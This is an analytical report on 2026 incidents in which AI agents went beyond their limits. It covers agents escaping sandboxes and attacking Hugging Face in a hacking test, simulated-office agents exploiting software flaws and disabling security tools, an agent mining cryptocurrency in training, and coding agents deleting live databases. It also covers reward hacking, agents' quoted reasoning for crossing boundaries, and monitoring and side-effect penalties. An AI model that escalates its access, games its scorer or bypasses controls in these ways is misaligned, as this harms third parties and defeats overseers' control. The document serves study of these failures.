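Anthropic's monitoring found that the model tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, most often when it lacked access it needed or when an outage or bug blocked its work. A completion is a single response, and a long task can take hundreds, so the share of long tasks affected is probably higher. In training, where Anthropic counted whole attempts at a task, the model tried to gain extra access in about 0.2% of them, and telling it not to did not always prevent this.

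Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when people were using the model for real work. Anthropic found very long sessions hard to imitate, and behaviour this rare may not show up in a small number of test runs. Mythos 5, which followed in June, still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions, according to Anthropic's system card.

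*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar case with a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one internal test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions ask for submissions on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, got out and submitted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on the submission.

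In this case, an agent got past a working security boundary during a task unrelated to security. The prompt didn't encourage this, but the model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. OpenAI lost control over when to publish a research result. It closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries credit it.

In another case, the same model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and deliberately evaded a safeguard that had blocked it. OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged the actions they missed to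 be low in severity. One of these was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on its machine, but it timed out before it did anything.

### Office tasks with pushy instructions

The wording of a request can make this behaviour more likely. In March, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported OpenAI's finding that its models could be too willing to work around restrictions, particularly when a request encouraged this. That same month, Irregular published experiments with much stronger encouragement.

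Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes a simulated company where agents built on publicly available models did routine jobs. In the first scenario, a user asked who the next chief executive would be. The answer was in an administrator-only report on the company's internal wiki. The research agent reported that it had no access. Its supervising agent had been told "Do not take no for an answer!" and ordered it to keep trying. The research agent then found a flaw in the wiki software, gave itself administrator access and read the report.

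In the second scenario, an agent running a backup server was asked to download a file that was malware, and security software blocked the download. The agent had been instructed not to accept errors "for any reason". In one run, it found an administrator's password in a script, switched off the security software and completed the download. In the third scenario, a user asked two agents that wrote social media posts to publish a post containing a password, and a filter blocked it. The agents gave up in most runs, but in some they got past the filter.

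Agents crossed a security boundary in all three scenarios. Nobody lost anything, because the network was a simulation.

The web summary of Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* is more dramatic than the full report. It says that agents hacked the systems around them without any adversarial prompting, and adds, "No one asked them to." But in the second and third scenarios, the person making the request was playing an attacker, who in the third falsely claimed that management had approved the post. The summary is right in a narrower sense, since no human told the agents to break in and their standing instructions did not mention security. In the first scenario, though, the supervising agent ordered the other to use every exploit it could.

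Irregular argues that companies commonly give agents motivational instructions because such instructions help agents finish their work. That is probably true, but Irregular doesn't report how the same agents behaved with neutral instructions or give overall success rates. The experiments are good evidence that ordinary agents can turn to hacking when an operator pushes them hard, but a company can't use them to estimate how likely this is with its own instructions.

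Irregular also cites two cases from outside its experiments. The first dates from February 2026, when a coding agent wanted to shut down a web server but ran into a demand for authentication. It got around this by finding another way to take full control of the machine. In the other case, a model collected login tokens from its environment, including one it knew belonged to a different user. Irregular's source for the first case is a Reddit post, so that case deserves less weight than the developers' own reports.

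### Cryptocurrency mining during training

A case at the Chinese technology company Alibaba is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an open-source model for agents that do work such as writing software. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including both attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

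The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred across several training runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The team found in its records that the agent had started the actions that caused the traffic. In one instance, it opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. It also mined cryptocurrency on processors meant for training. The prompts did not ask for either action, and the tasks did not require them.

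The team considers this a breach of the intended sandbox but doesn't say whether the agent broke through a network control or used a route that people had left open. The mining itself misused computing power that the agent already had. It took capacity away from training and raised costs. The team doesn't report the size of either effect or the number of episodes involved.

The paper attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning and calls it an "instrumental" side effect, which would fit the argument from instrumental convergence. But the team does not connect the mining to any task or reward, and it's unclear how mined coins could have improved the agent's score. Malicious software or instructions hidden in the training material might have produced similar records. The timing evidence makes a conventional break-in less likely, but it doesn't establish why the agent mined coins.

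### Coding agents that deleted live data

The clearest losses in everyday use come from coding agents that deleted things. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described one case in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted online as lifeof_jer in April 2026. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the company's live database and its backups with a single request to its hosting provider, Railway.

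The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* adds that the agent was trying to fix a credential mismatch. It used a token it had found, and the people at PocketOS hadn't realised that the token allowed this kind of deletion. The loss was temporary.

This case falls between carelessness and going around a control. The agent used a credential it had found on its own, much as Mythos Preview did at Anthropic. But no control blocked the request, and there is no sign that the agent was trying to defeat one. Crane reports that the agent afterwards listed the safety rules it had broken, which suggests that the prompt did not encourage the deletion. The list is weak evidence of the agent's reasons, because a chatbot's account of its own actions can be unreliable, as The Verge warns.

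Three other cases look like plain carelessness with permitted access:

- In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data. The Russian report by Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, treats the case as a lesson in the cost of giving an agent unlimited rights.
- A coding agent deleted 48,000 files because it mishandled a type of link between folders in Windows, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*.
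- An agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season, which had taken months. The case appears in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

A much larger collection, Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The total also includes inadvertent damage, so it is a poor guide to how often agents get around controls.

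### What companies choose to disclose

Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of METR's 24 public cases. That probably has more to do with how much Anthropic publishes than with how its models behave, since companies look better in this count if they don't report their failures. Google and Meta also gave METR access to their models, but none of the public cases comes from their documents. METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't disclose or never noticed.

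Public reports also probably give too much weight to careless deletions compared with cases where an agent bypasses a control unnoticed. The owner of a deleted database finds out quickly and may tell the press. If an agent uses somebody else's login and then finishes the job correctly, the user may never know. Such cases mostly come to light when a developer searches its own records.

On July 20, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since it restored access to its long-running model. By then, agents in OpenAI's security tests had broken into Hugging Face, a breach it disclosed the next day. The July 20 statement was accurate, but it covered only the redeployed model, so readers could not have used it to judge OpenAI's other agents.

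After the Hugging Face disclosure, METR called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review these investigations, with access to staff, complete transcripts, the models and their training data. Such a log would give companies less freedom to choose which cases the public hears about. Calculating an incident rate would also require companies to publish how many tasks their agents attempted and how many of those they monitored.

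## Why do agents look for a way around instead of stopping?

An agent that can't finish its task within the rules can stop, report the problem or look for another way. OpenAI thinks its agents kept looking in July because of a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persist over long runs, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assignments. The company also found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. AISI and Anthropic say their own instructions left the limits unclear. Some evidence supports each cause, but none explains every case.

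### Impossible tasks

No OpenAI model ever solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If OpenAI counted each task once, agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700 tasks there.

Some of the 198 tasks that no model has solved may be possible but too hard for current models. Some of the 700 are probably impossible to solve as intended, but an agent can sometimes get the flag through a different flaw, and OpenAI's scorer accepted that.

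The agents' own reasoning also connects impossible tasks to cheating. PHASEONE10841 discovered that it could write to the package store, but it didn't use this access to ask for help until about seven hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible. An agent that took part in the attack on Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside its scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

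But most agents with an unsolved task did not use the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 used the main board. If unsolved tasks made up 22% of the runs, thousands of agents had one and never used the board.

A small experiment also suggests that an impossible task isn't enough to make agents look for a way around. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave agents seven software-repair tasks. Each contained a real bug and a faulty test that no correct repair could pass. The only way to pass was to edit the test file, which the instructions forbade. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash made no forbidden edits in 46 runs without further prompting. They usually stopped, reported the conflict or kept to permitted work.

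Sol is one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, so the situation probably explains much of the difference in results. Zhang's agents had at most 50 turns, while ExploitGym agents could run for days. Zhang's agents also had a rule about one file and a list of acceptable actions that included stopping and asking a human.

An agent may go outside the bounds of its task even when the task is possible. In AISI's test, some agents acted against outsiders although they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

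### Long runs and persistent models

OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board when it allowed them more reasoning. It gave some agents far more reasoning than its products allow, to measure the most the agents could do.

More time could have this effect without making an agent more reckless. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each hour of trying something out of bounds. The chance that it does so at least once in *n* hours is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1% after an hour, 21% after a day and just over 50% after three days. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows why a short test can miss behaviour that is common in long runs.

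Run length may also account for part of the 93%, rather than how agents with impossible tasks reacted to being stuck. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, while one with an impossible task may keep going until its budget runs out. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by comparing agents with solved and unsolved tasks after the same amount of work, but it doesn't report this comparison.

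Models also differ in how readily they give up. When agents failed to escape a container in tests by Marchand and colleagues, older Claude models kept trying until they had used their whole token budget, while several GPT models often refused partway through or declared the task unsolvable. The agents had been told to escape, so those that persisted were following instructions, but the difference between models suggests that developers can shape how readily a model gives up.

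OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack to be highly persistent, and found that its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task. Developers have good reasons to want persistence, since an agent that stops at the first error isn't much use for work that takes days. It can also be hard to tell in advance whether an agent's next attempt will be a clever solution or a break-in.

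### Messages from other agents

OpenAI's third factor, the influence of other agents, is harder to assess. More than 90% of the agents that had been on the board for a while joined the attack on Hugging Face. But agents that found the board had usually already been looking for a way around their task, so they were more inclined to join than a random agent.

Zhang tested whether agents would copy a bad example. In some runs, the agent learned that another agent had edited the forbidden test file without being punished. No agent copied the edit. A forged message authorising the edit was more effective. With a full set of tools, Sol accepted the message and made the edit in two of seven runs. Gemini did so in one of five runs under a different prompt, then undid the change.

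The samples are tiny, but they suggest that agents respond more to apparent permission than to a bad example. Agents on the message board handed out assignments, which is closer to permission, and Wijk and colleagues think the recipients may have taken these for instructions. Agents also posted working exploits and stolen credentials there, so an agent that would never have found a way into Hugging Face by itself only had to use them.

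### How training rewards going out of bounds

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior the scorer rewards. If the scorer checks only the result, a cheat that produces the right result gets the same reward as an honest solution.

Broken tasks make this much worse. One common training method compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. If 50 honest attempts and one cheat pass out of 100 attempts at a solvable task, the average is 0.51. Each successful attempt is 0.49 above that, so training strengthens the cheat along with 50 honest solutions. If the task is impossible and only one of the 100 attempts passes, by cheating, the average is 0.01. The cheat is 0.99 above that and every honest attempt is slightly below, so training strengthens only the cheat and makes honest failure less likely.

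OpenAI gives a real example of a broken task. During training, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a simulated social media site, but the site had no function for setting the time. The agent searched its surroundings and found that its browser ran with administrator rights. It used the browser to give itself the same rights, then changed the post's timestamp from outside the site. The agent received the reward because the post showed the correct time.

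The agent that had to recreate a software library could have done so legitimately, by sending inputs to the hidden original, observing the outputs and writing a program that behaved the same way. Instead, it used a weakness in this arrangement to copy the original. Training can reward a break-in even when the task is possible, as long as breaking in is easier than doing the work and the scorer can't detect the difference.

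OpenAI then used AI to review the written reasoning from its past training and found that agents probed infrastructure outside their task increasingly often over part of one training run that contributed to the research model. Cheating overall also increased over the runs behind the incident, though most of it was milder, such as finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history.

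OpenAI says it has closed the vast majority of the loopholes it has observed. Closing a loophole stops training from rewarding its use, but the model may already have learned something more general, such as that exploring the environment helps when the expected tools don't work. That lesson would carry over to tasks the model had never seen. Sometimes it is also the right lesson, because people want agents to find shortcuts. OpenAI admits that this makes it hard to draw the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable shortcuts in training.

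Other developers have run into similar problems. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes agents that used tools they had been told not to use when the scorer did not check for this. *CheatBench* (2026), a study of cheating by agents, reports that Anthropic rolled back a training run after its agents learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

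The rise in probing doesn't prove that rewards caused it, since a model that is becoming more capable might probe more often because it gets better at finding things to probe. OpenAI doesn't compare its research model with one trained the same way but without the rewarded break-ins. Controlled experiments give more support to the reward explanation. Zhang cites a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, in which mild forms of gaming a task led to tampering with the reward itself, and a 2026 study by Qi and colleagues, in which reward-seeking agents broke rules in simulated security tasks.

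### Missing limits

AISI lists four factors behind its own incident: the agent's persistence, a hard task that a prompt error sometimes made harder, open internet access without monitoring designed for the test, and no instruction against deceiving people or misusing the access. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report lists five possible factors, including the safeguards that AISI had switched off.

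The lack of monitoring explains why the behaviour lasted for three days, but not why it started. Internet access made the actions possible, but agents in most of the 122 runs had the same access and took no unsanctioned action. Of these factors, only the missing instruction and the prompt error relate directly to what an agent thought it was supposed to do.

AISI's technical report says clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour (quoted in Schneier on Security, *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior". The comparison works best where nobody has ruled out the harmful route, since a genie grants the wish as worded.

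This explanation works less well for GPT-5.6 Sol. Country News' *OpenAI Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* reported that OpenAI said both of Sol's unapproved actions in the AISI test used the internet in ways the prompt had forbidden. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that the prompt gave no explicit instructions on using the open internet. Both statements could be true if Sol used the internet to reach something that the prompt had separately prohibited.

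In ExploitGym, the prompt told OpenAI's agents to use only the assigned flaw and warned that they would fail if they used another route. They also understood that Hugging Face was out of scope. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

Anthropic had more success with an explicit rule, which stopped Claude Opus 4.7 completely when researchers replayed its incident. The models and situations differ in many ways, but the content of the rules may matter too. Anthropic's rule put a particular system off limits, while the ExploitGym rule defined what counted as a pass, and many agents treated it as another obstacle to passing.

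A prompt's wording can also affect what an agent does instead of cheating. In Zhang's tests, Fable didn't cheat with either of two prompts. With a detailed prompt, it reported the broken task to a human in all 13 ordinary runs. With a shorter prompt that told it to stop if a test was faulty, it made no reports in seven runs.

An agent can lose even a good instruction during a long run. When the record of the run no longer fits in the model's context window, the harness may replace it with a summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested what happens if the summary omits a rule. In one case, a user had asked an agent not to delete any email and to wait for confirmation. The summary left this out, and the agent deleted three messages. Forgetting probably doesn't explain the attack on Hugging Face, because those agents discussed their restriction at length and put great effort into getting around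 it.

A written rule also doesn't change what an agent is able to do. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) argues that scope constrains an agent only when engineers translate it into permissions and network routes. With those in place, an agent that breaks a rule in its prompt still has to get past a technical control.

### The effect of the harness

In ExploitGym runs after the incident, OpenAI compared the short, generic instructions it uses to test research models with the harness and instructions from its products. It found that a different harness could cut break-ins more than a hundredfold.

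This is strong evidence that the behaviour isn't a fixed property of a model. OpenAI's standard instructions for its coding agent Codex encourage it to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, and agents seem to respond to them even during a hacking exercise.

There are several reasons to be careful with the figure:

- OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says the rate "can" fall this far, so a hundredfold may be the best result and not the typical one. It names the harness as ChatGPT's in one passage and Codex's in another.
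- It changed the harness and the instructions together, so nobody can tell which of them made the difference.
- It doesn't say how many tasks the agents still solved. An agent that gives up earlier will also break into fewer systems.
- It doesn't name the model. OpenAI locked the research model away in July, so the experiments probably did not include it.

A hundredfold reduction may also not be enough at this scale. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so a reduction of that size would still leave about seven. A single agent found both the working credentials and the first flaw in the company's servers.

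Harnesses can also change behaviour in less helpful ways. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested agents on simulated office work. In one harness, GPT-5.4 refused 39 runs after seeing a warning that authentication was disabled, but in another it saw the same warning and carried on. All six models in the study probed the software that ran the test without being asked.

### Solutions or the scorer?

OpenAI and the METR team give different accounts of what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. This rests on the team's sample of 100 agents. An AI classifier could assign several motives to each:

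| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

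When limited to one main motive per agent, the classifier labeled about 60% of the agents as seeking the scorer and about 30% as seeking solutions or other agents' attempts. The investigators did not check the labels in detail, and they found the two motives hard to tell apart, since an agent seeking information about the scorer might look for it in the record of another attempt.

METR's account fits the agents' situation in July better. Many of them were confident that their task had no legitimate solution, so there was none to steal. They could already work out their flag, but they lacked a way to get it past the judge they expected to review their work. OpenAI's account fits some of the earlier behaviour, such as when the agent in May searched Hugging Face for a missing file.

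Readers can check METR's report more easily than OpenAI's. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI's report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning, whereas METR's quotes it extensively.

Both accounts agree that the agents were trying to pass, and they kept trying after the warning in the prompt deterred them from simply submitting the flag they had worked out. Instead of giving up, they looked for a more elaborate cheat. Many of them might never have turned to Hugging Face if they had known that OpenAI used no judge.

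### Is access useful for almost any goal?

Two-thirds of the sampled agents wanted infrastructure or credentials in general, and many had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help them. This resembles instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with almost any goal will tend to gather resources, preserve themselves and resist interference. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), but noted that designers could counteract these tendencies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

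Let *p* be an agent's chance of success with the access it has, and *q* its chance with more. The agent doesn't have to use the extra access, so *q* is at least as high as *p*. Whatever its goal, an agent that cares only about success gains by seeking more access whenever *q* − *p* is greater than *c*, the total downside of seeking it. That downside includes the effort, the risk of getting caught and any weight the agent gives to the rules.

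The value of *c* therefore determines how dangerous such an agent is. On an impossible task, *p* is zero within the rules, so even a small *q* can make a break-in worthwhile to the agent. A test that doesn't penalise failed attempts keeps *c* low, and training that rewards successful attempts may teach the model to give the rules little weight, so the causes in this section can have a much stronger effect together than separately.

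The cases moderately support the claim about resources. An agent filling in a spreadsheet tried to get internet access, one looking for a protein file used a stranger's exposed access token, and one changing the time on a post took administrator rights. Agents in a hacking test went after all three. The tasks were quite different, but the agents had similar training and usually needed the access for the task at hand. A learned habit of probing when stuck would produce the same behaviour, even if the agents never calculated what is useful in general.

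The claims about self-preservation and resisting interference have much less support. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, the agents that noticed either waited or told the others. Agents did create spare administrator accounts and store their notes outside their own runs, but this preserved their access and their work, not the agents themselves. None of this is a proper test of self-preservation, since many of the volunteers thought they had nothing left to lose, and the agents that stopped on July 12 seem to have had no warning.

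ndurner, in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, passes on a useful distinction from a commentator called prinz, who described the models as misaligned in their means but not their ends. They pursued the goal they had been given by routes that were off limits. The same article reports the view of the researcher Herbie Bradley that a case of reward hacking does not imply the more dangerous properties that instrumental convergence predicts.

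Bradley is right that reward hacking by agents with strong security skills is enough to explain the cases, without self-preservation or resistance to correction. But the instrumental argument is compatible with that explanation. Reward hacking describes what the agents were trying to do, which was to pass by an unintended route, and the instrumental argument explains why stolen credentials would help. So even an agent with a harmless assignment can have a reason to break into other people's systems.

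An agent that gathered access while its task was going well, or kept that access after finishing, would be stronger evidence for the instrumental argument. The closest case is the agent at Alibaba that mined cryptocurrency during training, because its tasks did not require money or extra computing power, but nobody has established why it did this.

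## Why do the costs to other people weigh so little in the agents' choices?

When a company finds an intruder in its systems, its staff must work out what the intruder accessed, replace every credential it might have seen and tell the people affected. This work, called incident response, can take weeks. The company may also lose its customers' trust. An agent could treat this harm as a reason not to break in, but very little in its situation leads it to do so.

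One reason is that the agents' scores don't include harm to other people. An ExploitGym agent got the same score whether it left Hugging Face alone or took over its clusters. The people harmed also can't change the score. Hugging Face's security staff, for example, could not deduct points from an agent in OpenAI's test.

The costs also come too late. Reinforcement learning tries to raise the total reward that an agent collects during its run:

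G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step and T is the last step. If an intrusion creates a month of work for somebody, starting two days after step T, none of that work appears in G. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had stopped running before the company shut out the rest.

Agents' own estimates could also leave out the costs to other people. The agent that called off its own experiment on the scorer had estimated how the experiment would affect its chance of passing. It put the chance of the experiment helping below 5% and the chance of it ruining the task at perhaps more than 20%, Wijk and colleagues report.

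Models may still have some concern for outsiders even if no scorer rewards it, because they also learn about harm from their training text and from safety training.

### An invented example

Suppose passing the task is worth 1 to an agent. The intended route succeeds 2% of the time and a forbidden route 30% of the time, but the forbidden route does harm to someone else of 5 on the same scale. Let *w* be the weight the agent gives that harm, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means counting it in full.

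Staying within bounds is worth 0.02 to the agent, and crossing is worth 0.30 − 5*w*. The agent therefore stays within bounds only if *w* is greater than 0.056. Even an agent that gives a stranger's loss only a tenth of its full weight will stay within bounds.

If the agent thinks there is only a 5% chance that the target is real, the expected harm falls from 5 to 0.25. Even at *w* = 1, crossing is then worth 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. This is more than 0.02, so even an agent that fully counts the harm to strangers breaks in.

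If *q* is the chance the agent gives to the target being real, it stops only when *w* × *q* is greater than 0.056:

| Weight on harm (*w*) | Believed chance that the target is real (*q*) | Value of crossing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.30 | Crosses |
| 0.05 | 100% | 0.05 | Crosses |
| 0.10 | 100% | −0.20 | Stops |
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | Crosses |
| 1 | 10% | −0.20 | Stops |

Indifference and false belief are therefore separate faults that need different remedies, although they can lead to the same break-in. A completely indifferent agent won't act differently if told that its target is real, and making an agent care more about victims doesn't help much if it is convinced that there aren't any.

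In Anthropic's cases, Claude models often mistook real targets for simulated ones, and this played at least some part in what they did. The same mistake doesn't explain the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents wrote about the company as a real outside service.

Doubt about whether a target is real is also a poor excuse when the possible harm is large. If the harm were 50 instead of 5, a 5% chance would make the expected harm 2.5, and any weight above about 0.11 would stop the agent. The weight needed also depends on the difficulty of the task. If the intended route worked 25% of the time, a weight of just over 0.01 would be enough, so the nearly impossible task requires more than five times as much concern for other people.

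Agents probably don't decide by using a formula like this. The example only shows that a small weight on the costs to other people is enough to prevent a break-in, and that an agent can fail in two ways.

### Penalising side effects

Researchers studied this problem before language-model agents existed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose only objective is to move a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot may knock it over, because the objective doesn't include the vase. An objective that covers only part of the world implicitly gives no value to the rest, and designers can't list everything that an agent should leave alone.

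One possible solution is a general penalty for changing things:

R′ = R − λD

R is the reward for the task, D measures how much the agent has affected its surroundings, and λ is the weight on D. If D is 5 for the break-in in the example and 0 for the intended route, λ has the same effect as *w*, and any value above 0.056 leads the agent to take the intended route.

Setting λ too high causes a different problem, because legitimate work also changes things. Suppose the intended route has a D of 0.1. Once λ is above 0.2, the penalty for trying is larger than the 0.02 the agent can expect to gain, so it does best by doing nothing. The designers would need to choose a value between about 0.057 and 0.2 without knowing these limits in advance.

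D is even harder to define. If D counted every difference from the starting state, the agent would be penalised for things other people did, and might have a reason to stop them. Researchers therefore measure the agent's effect against a baseline, such as what would have happened if it had done nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure the options that an agent destroys. The reachability of a state depends on how quickly the agent could get there. If it takes *N* steps, reachability is γᴺ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. A nearby state therefore scores close to 1 and an unreachable one scores 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

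D = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(*b*; *s*) − R(*x*; *s*), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states, *x* is the current state, *b* is the baseline state, and R(*x*; *s*) is the reachability of state *s* from *x*. Breaking the vase incurs a large penalty because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. Moving the vase to a shelf incurs a small penalty because the agent can put it back.

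"Stepwise" refers to the baseline, which is what would happen if the agent did nothing from the current step on. If the baseline were instead what would happen if the agent did nothing from the beginning, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have fallen if the agent had never acted.

A second measure, attainable utility preservation, comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. It gives the agent a set of extra goals and looks at how much an action changes its ability to achieve them. Leaving out a scaling factor, the penalty is:

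D = Σ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent can expect to do on extra goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, it penalises gains in ability as well as losses.

An agent that steals an administrator's password hasn't destroyed any options, so relative reachability might barely penalise the theft. Attainable utility preservation would penalise it heavily, because the password helps with many different goals. That makes it a much better fit for what happened in July, when agents mostly gathered access and copied data.

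### Why staff time and reputation don't fit

Both groups of researchers tested their measures in small simulated worlds, where a program can keep track of the possible states. Nobody could list the states of the internet, and even with a perfect list, these measures would probably miss much of the harm an intrusion causes.

Relative reachability can miss lost staff time. If an agent could easily undo everything it did, the measure would show little damage. But the victim doesn't know what the intruder did, so its staff have to search its systems and replace credentials. They lose that time even if the systems end up looking much as they did before.

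Reputation depends on what other people think, often long after the agent has stopped. It also depends on events the agent doesn't control, such as how openly the victim explains the breach and whether the press covers it. A designer would have to predict all this when the agent acts and then decide how much of the loss was the agent's fault.

A more serious objection is that penalising agents directly for lost reputation or staff hours could teach them to conceal their break-ins. Companies only spend time on an intrusion, and only lose trust over it, if somebody finds out, so an agent could reduce its penalty by hiding what it had done. An agent that reported its own mistake would raise its penalty, because the report would create work. It makes more sense to penalise the unauthorised access itself, whether or not anyone notices.

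### What newer tests measure

Much of the recent research on harmful choices has been about dramatic conflicts, such as whether a model will blackmail an executive to avoid replacement. Studies from 2025 typically reported how often a model did this. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 cover more ordinary damage.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines collateral damage as any change an agent makes that the user didn't authorise. For example, a user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also adds a comment to the company's internal ticket. Each of the paper's 201 tasks involves email, calendars or support tickets and comes with a list of permitted changes. Eleven models completed most of the tasks, but they caused collateral damage in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. In about half of those cases, the damage affected somebody outside the user's workspace.

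The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the two models completed similar numbers of tasks. A model's success rate is therefore a poor guide to how much it will change beyond its task.

The overall figure partly reflects a strict rule for ambiguous requests. If the user asks the agent to forward an email and two emails fit the description, any change the agent makes before asking counts as damage, even if it guesses correctly. Models broke this rule in 38.8% of such runs, although their instructions told them to ask. On the other tasks, the rate of collateral damage was 8.4%, and among successful runs it was 4.1%.

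The definition counts an unauthorised change whether or not anybody notices it, which avoids the problem with hidden damage. But it doesn't measure how bad the change is, so an unnecessary comment on a ticket counts as collateral damage just as a cancelled series of meetings does.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on tasks where the obvious solution can damage something. In one task, the agent has to write a script that adds the contents of one file to another, without duplicating them if the user runs it again. One agent prevented duplicates by emptying the first file, which the user had never asked it to change. An ordinary test would have passed the script because the second file was correct.

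The agents completed 95% of the 150 tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the harm each task was designed to detect. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, the safest model tested, did so on fewer than 45%. These figures don't estimate how often agents cause damage in normal use, because the researchers kept rewording each task until an agent both completed it and caused harm, then selected the best examples. But the final tests used stronger models that played no part in choosing the tasks, so greater ability alone didn't solve the problem.

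Neither benchmark measures how an agent weighs a harm it knows about, which is *w* in the example. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) come closer in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They first asked a model to compare pairs of goals by importance and pairs of harms by severity, then made it choose between giving up a goal and doing a harm to protect it. The sum of a score for the goal and a score for the harm explained more than half of the variation in the model's choices on combinations held back from the analysis.

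A more important goal pushed the model towards the harmful choice by a similar amount whatever the harm was. This suggests that the model was weighing the goal against the harm, rather than applying an absolute ban on harm. The result comes from a single older model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, answering with one word, so it may not apply to the agents in the 2026 incidents.

The study also warns that a model's rate of harm can be low because the model rarely gets far enough to choose. The harmful-action rate is the share of runs in which the model reaches a decision, multiplied by the share of those decisions that are harmful. A rate of 10% could mean that the model always reaches a decision and refuses nine times out of ten, or that it reaches a decision in only 10% of runs and chooses harm every time. In the simulated office tests, the rate was low mostly because the model failed to reach a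 decision. More capable agents get further, so a rate that is low for this reason could rise as models improve.

### What the agents wrote about Hugging Face

The agents' reasoning shows that many knew the attack was wrong or at least outside their task. Wijk and colleagues used other AI agents to search samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs of this. The attacking agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and the search found none that had decided the attack on Hugging Face was a legitimate part of the exercise. One agent asked itself whether an action would be ethical and in scope.

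OpenAI quotes another agent that described using a leaked token to attack a third party as "arguably unauthorized" and potentially risky. Its next thought was "Yet goal solution."

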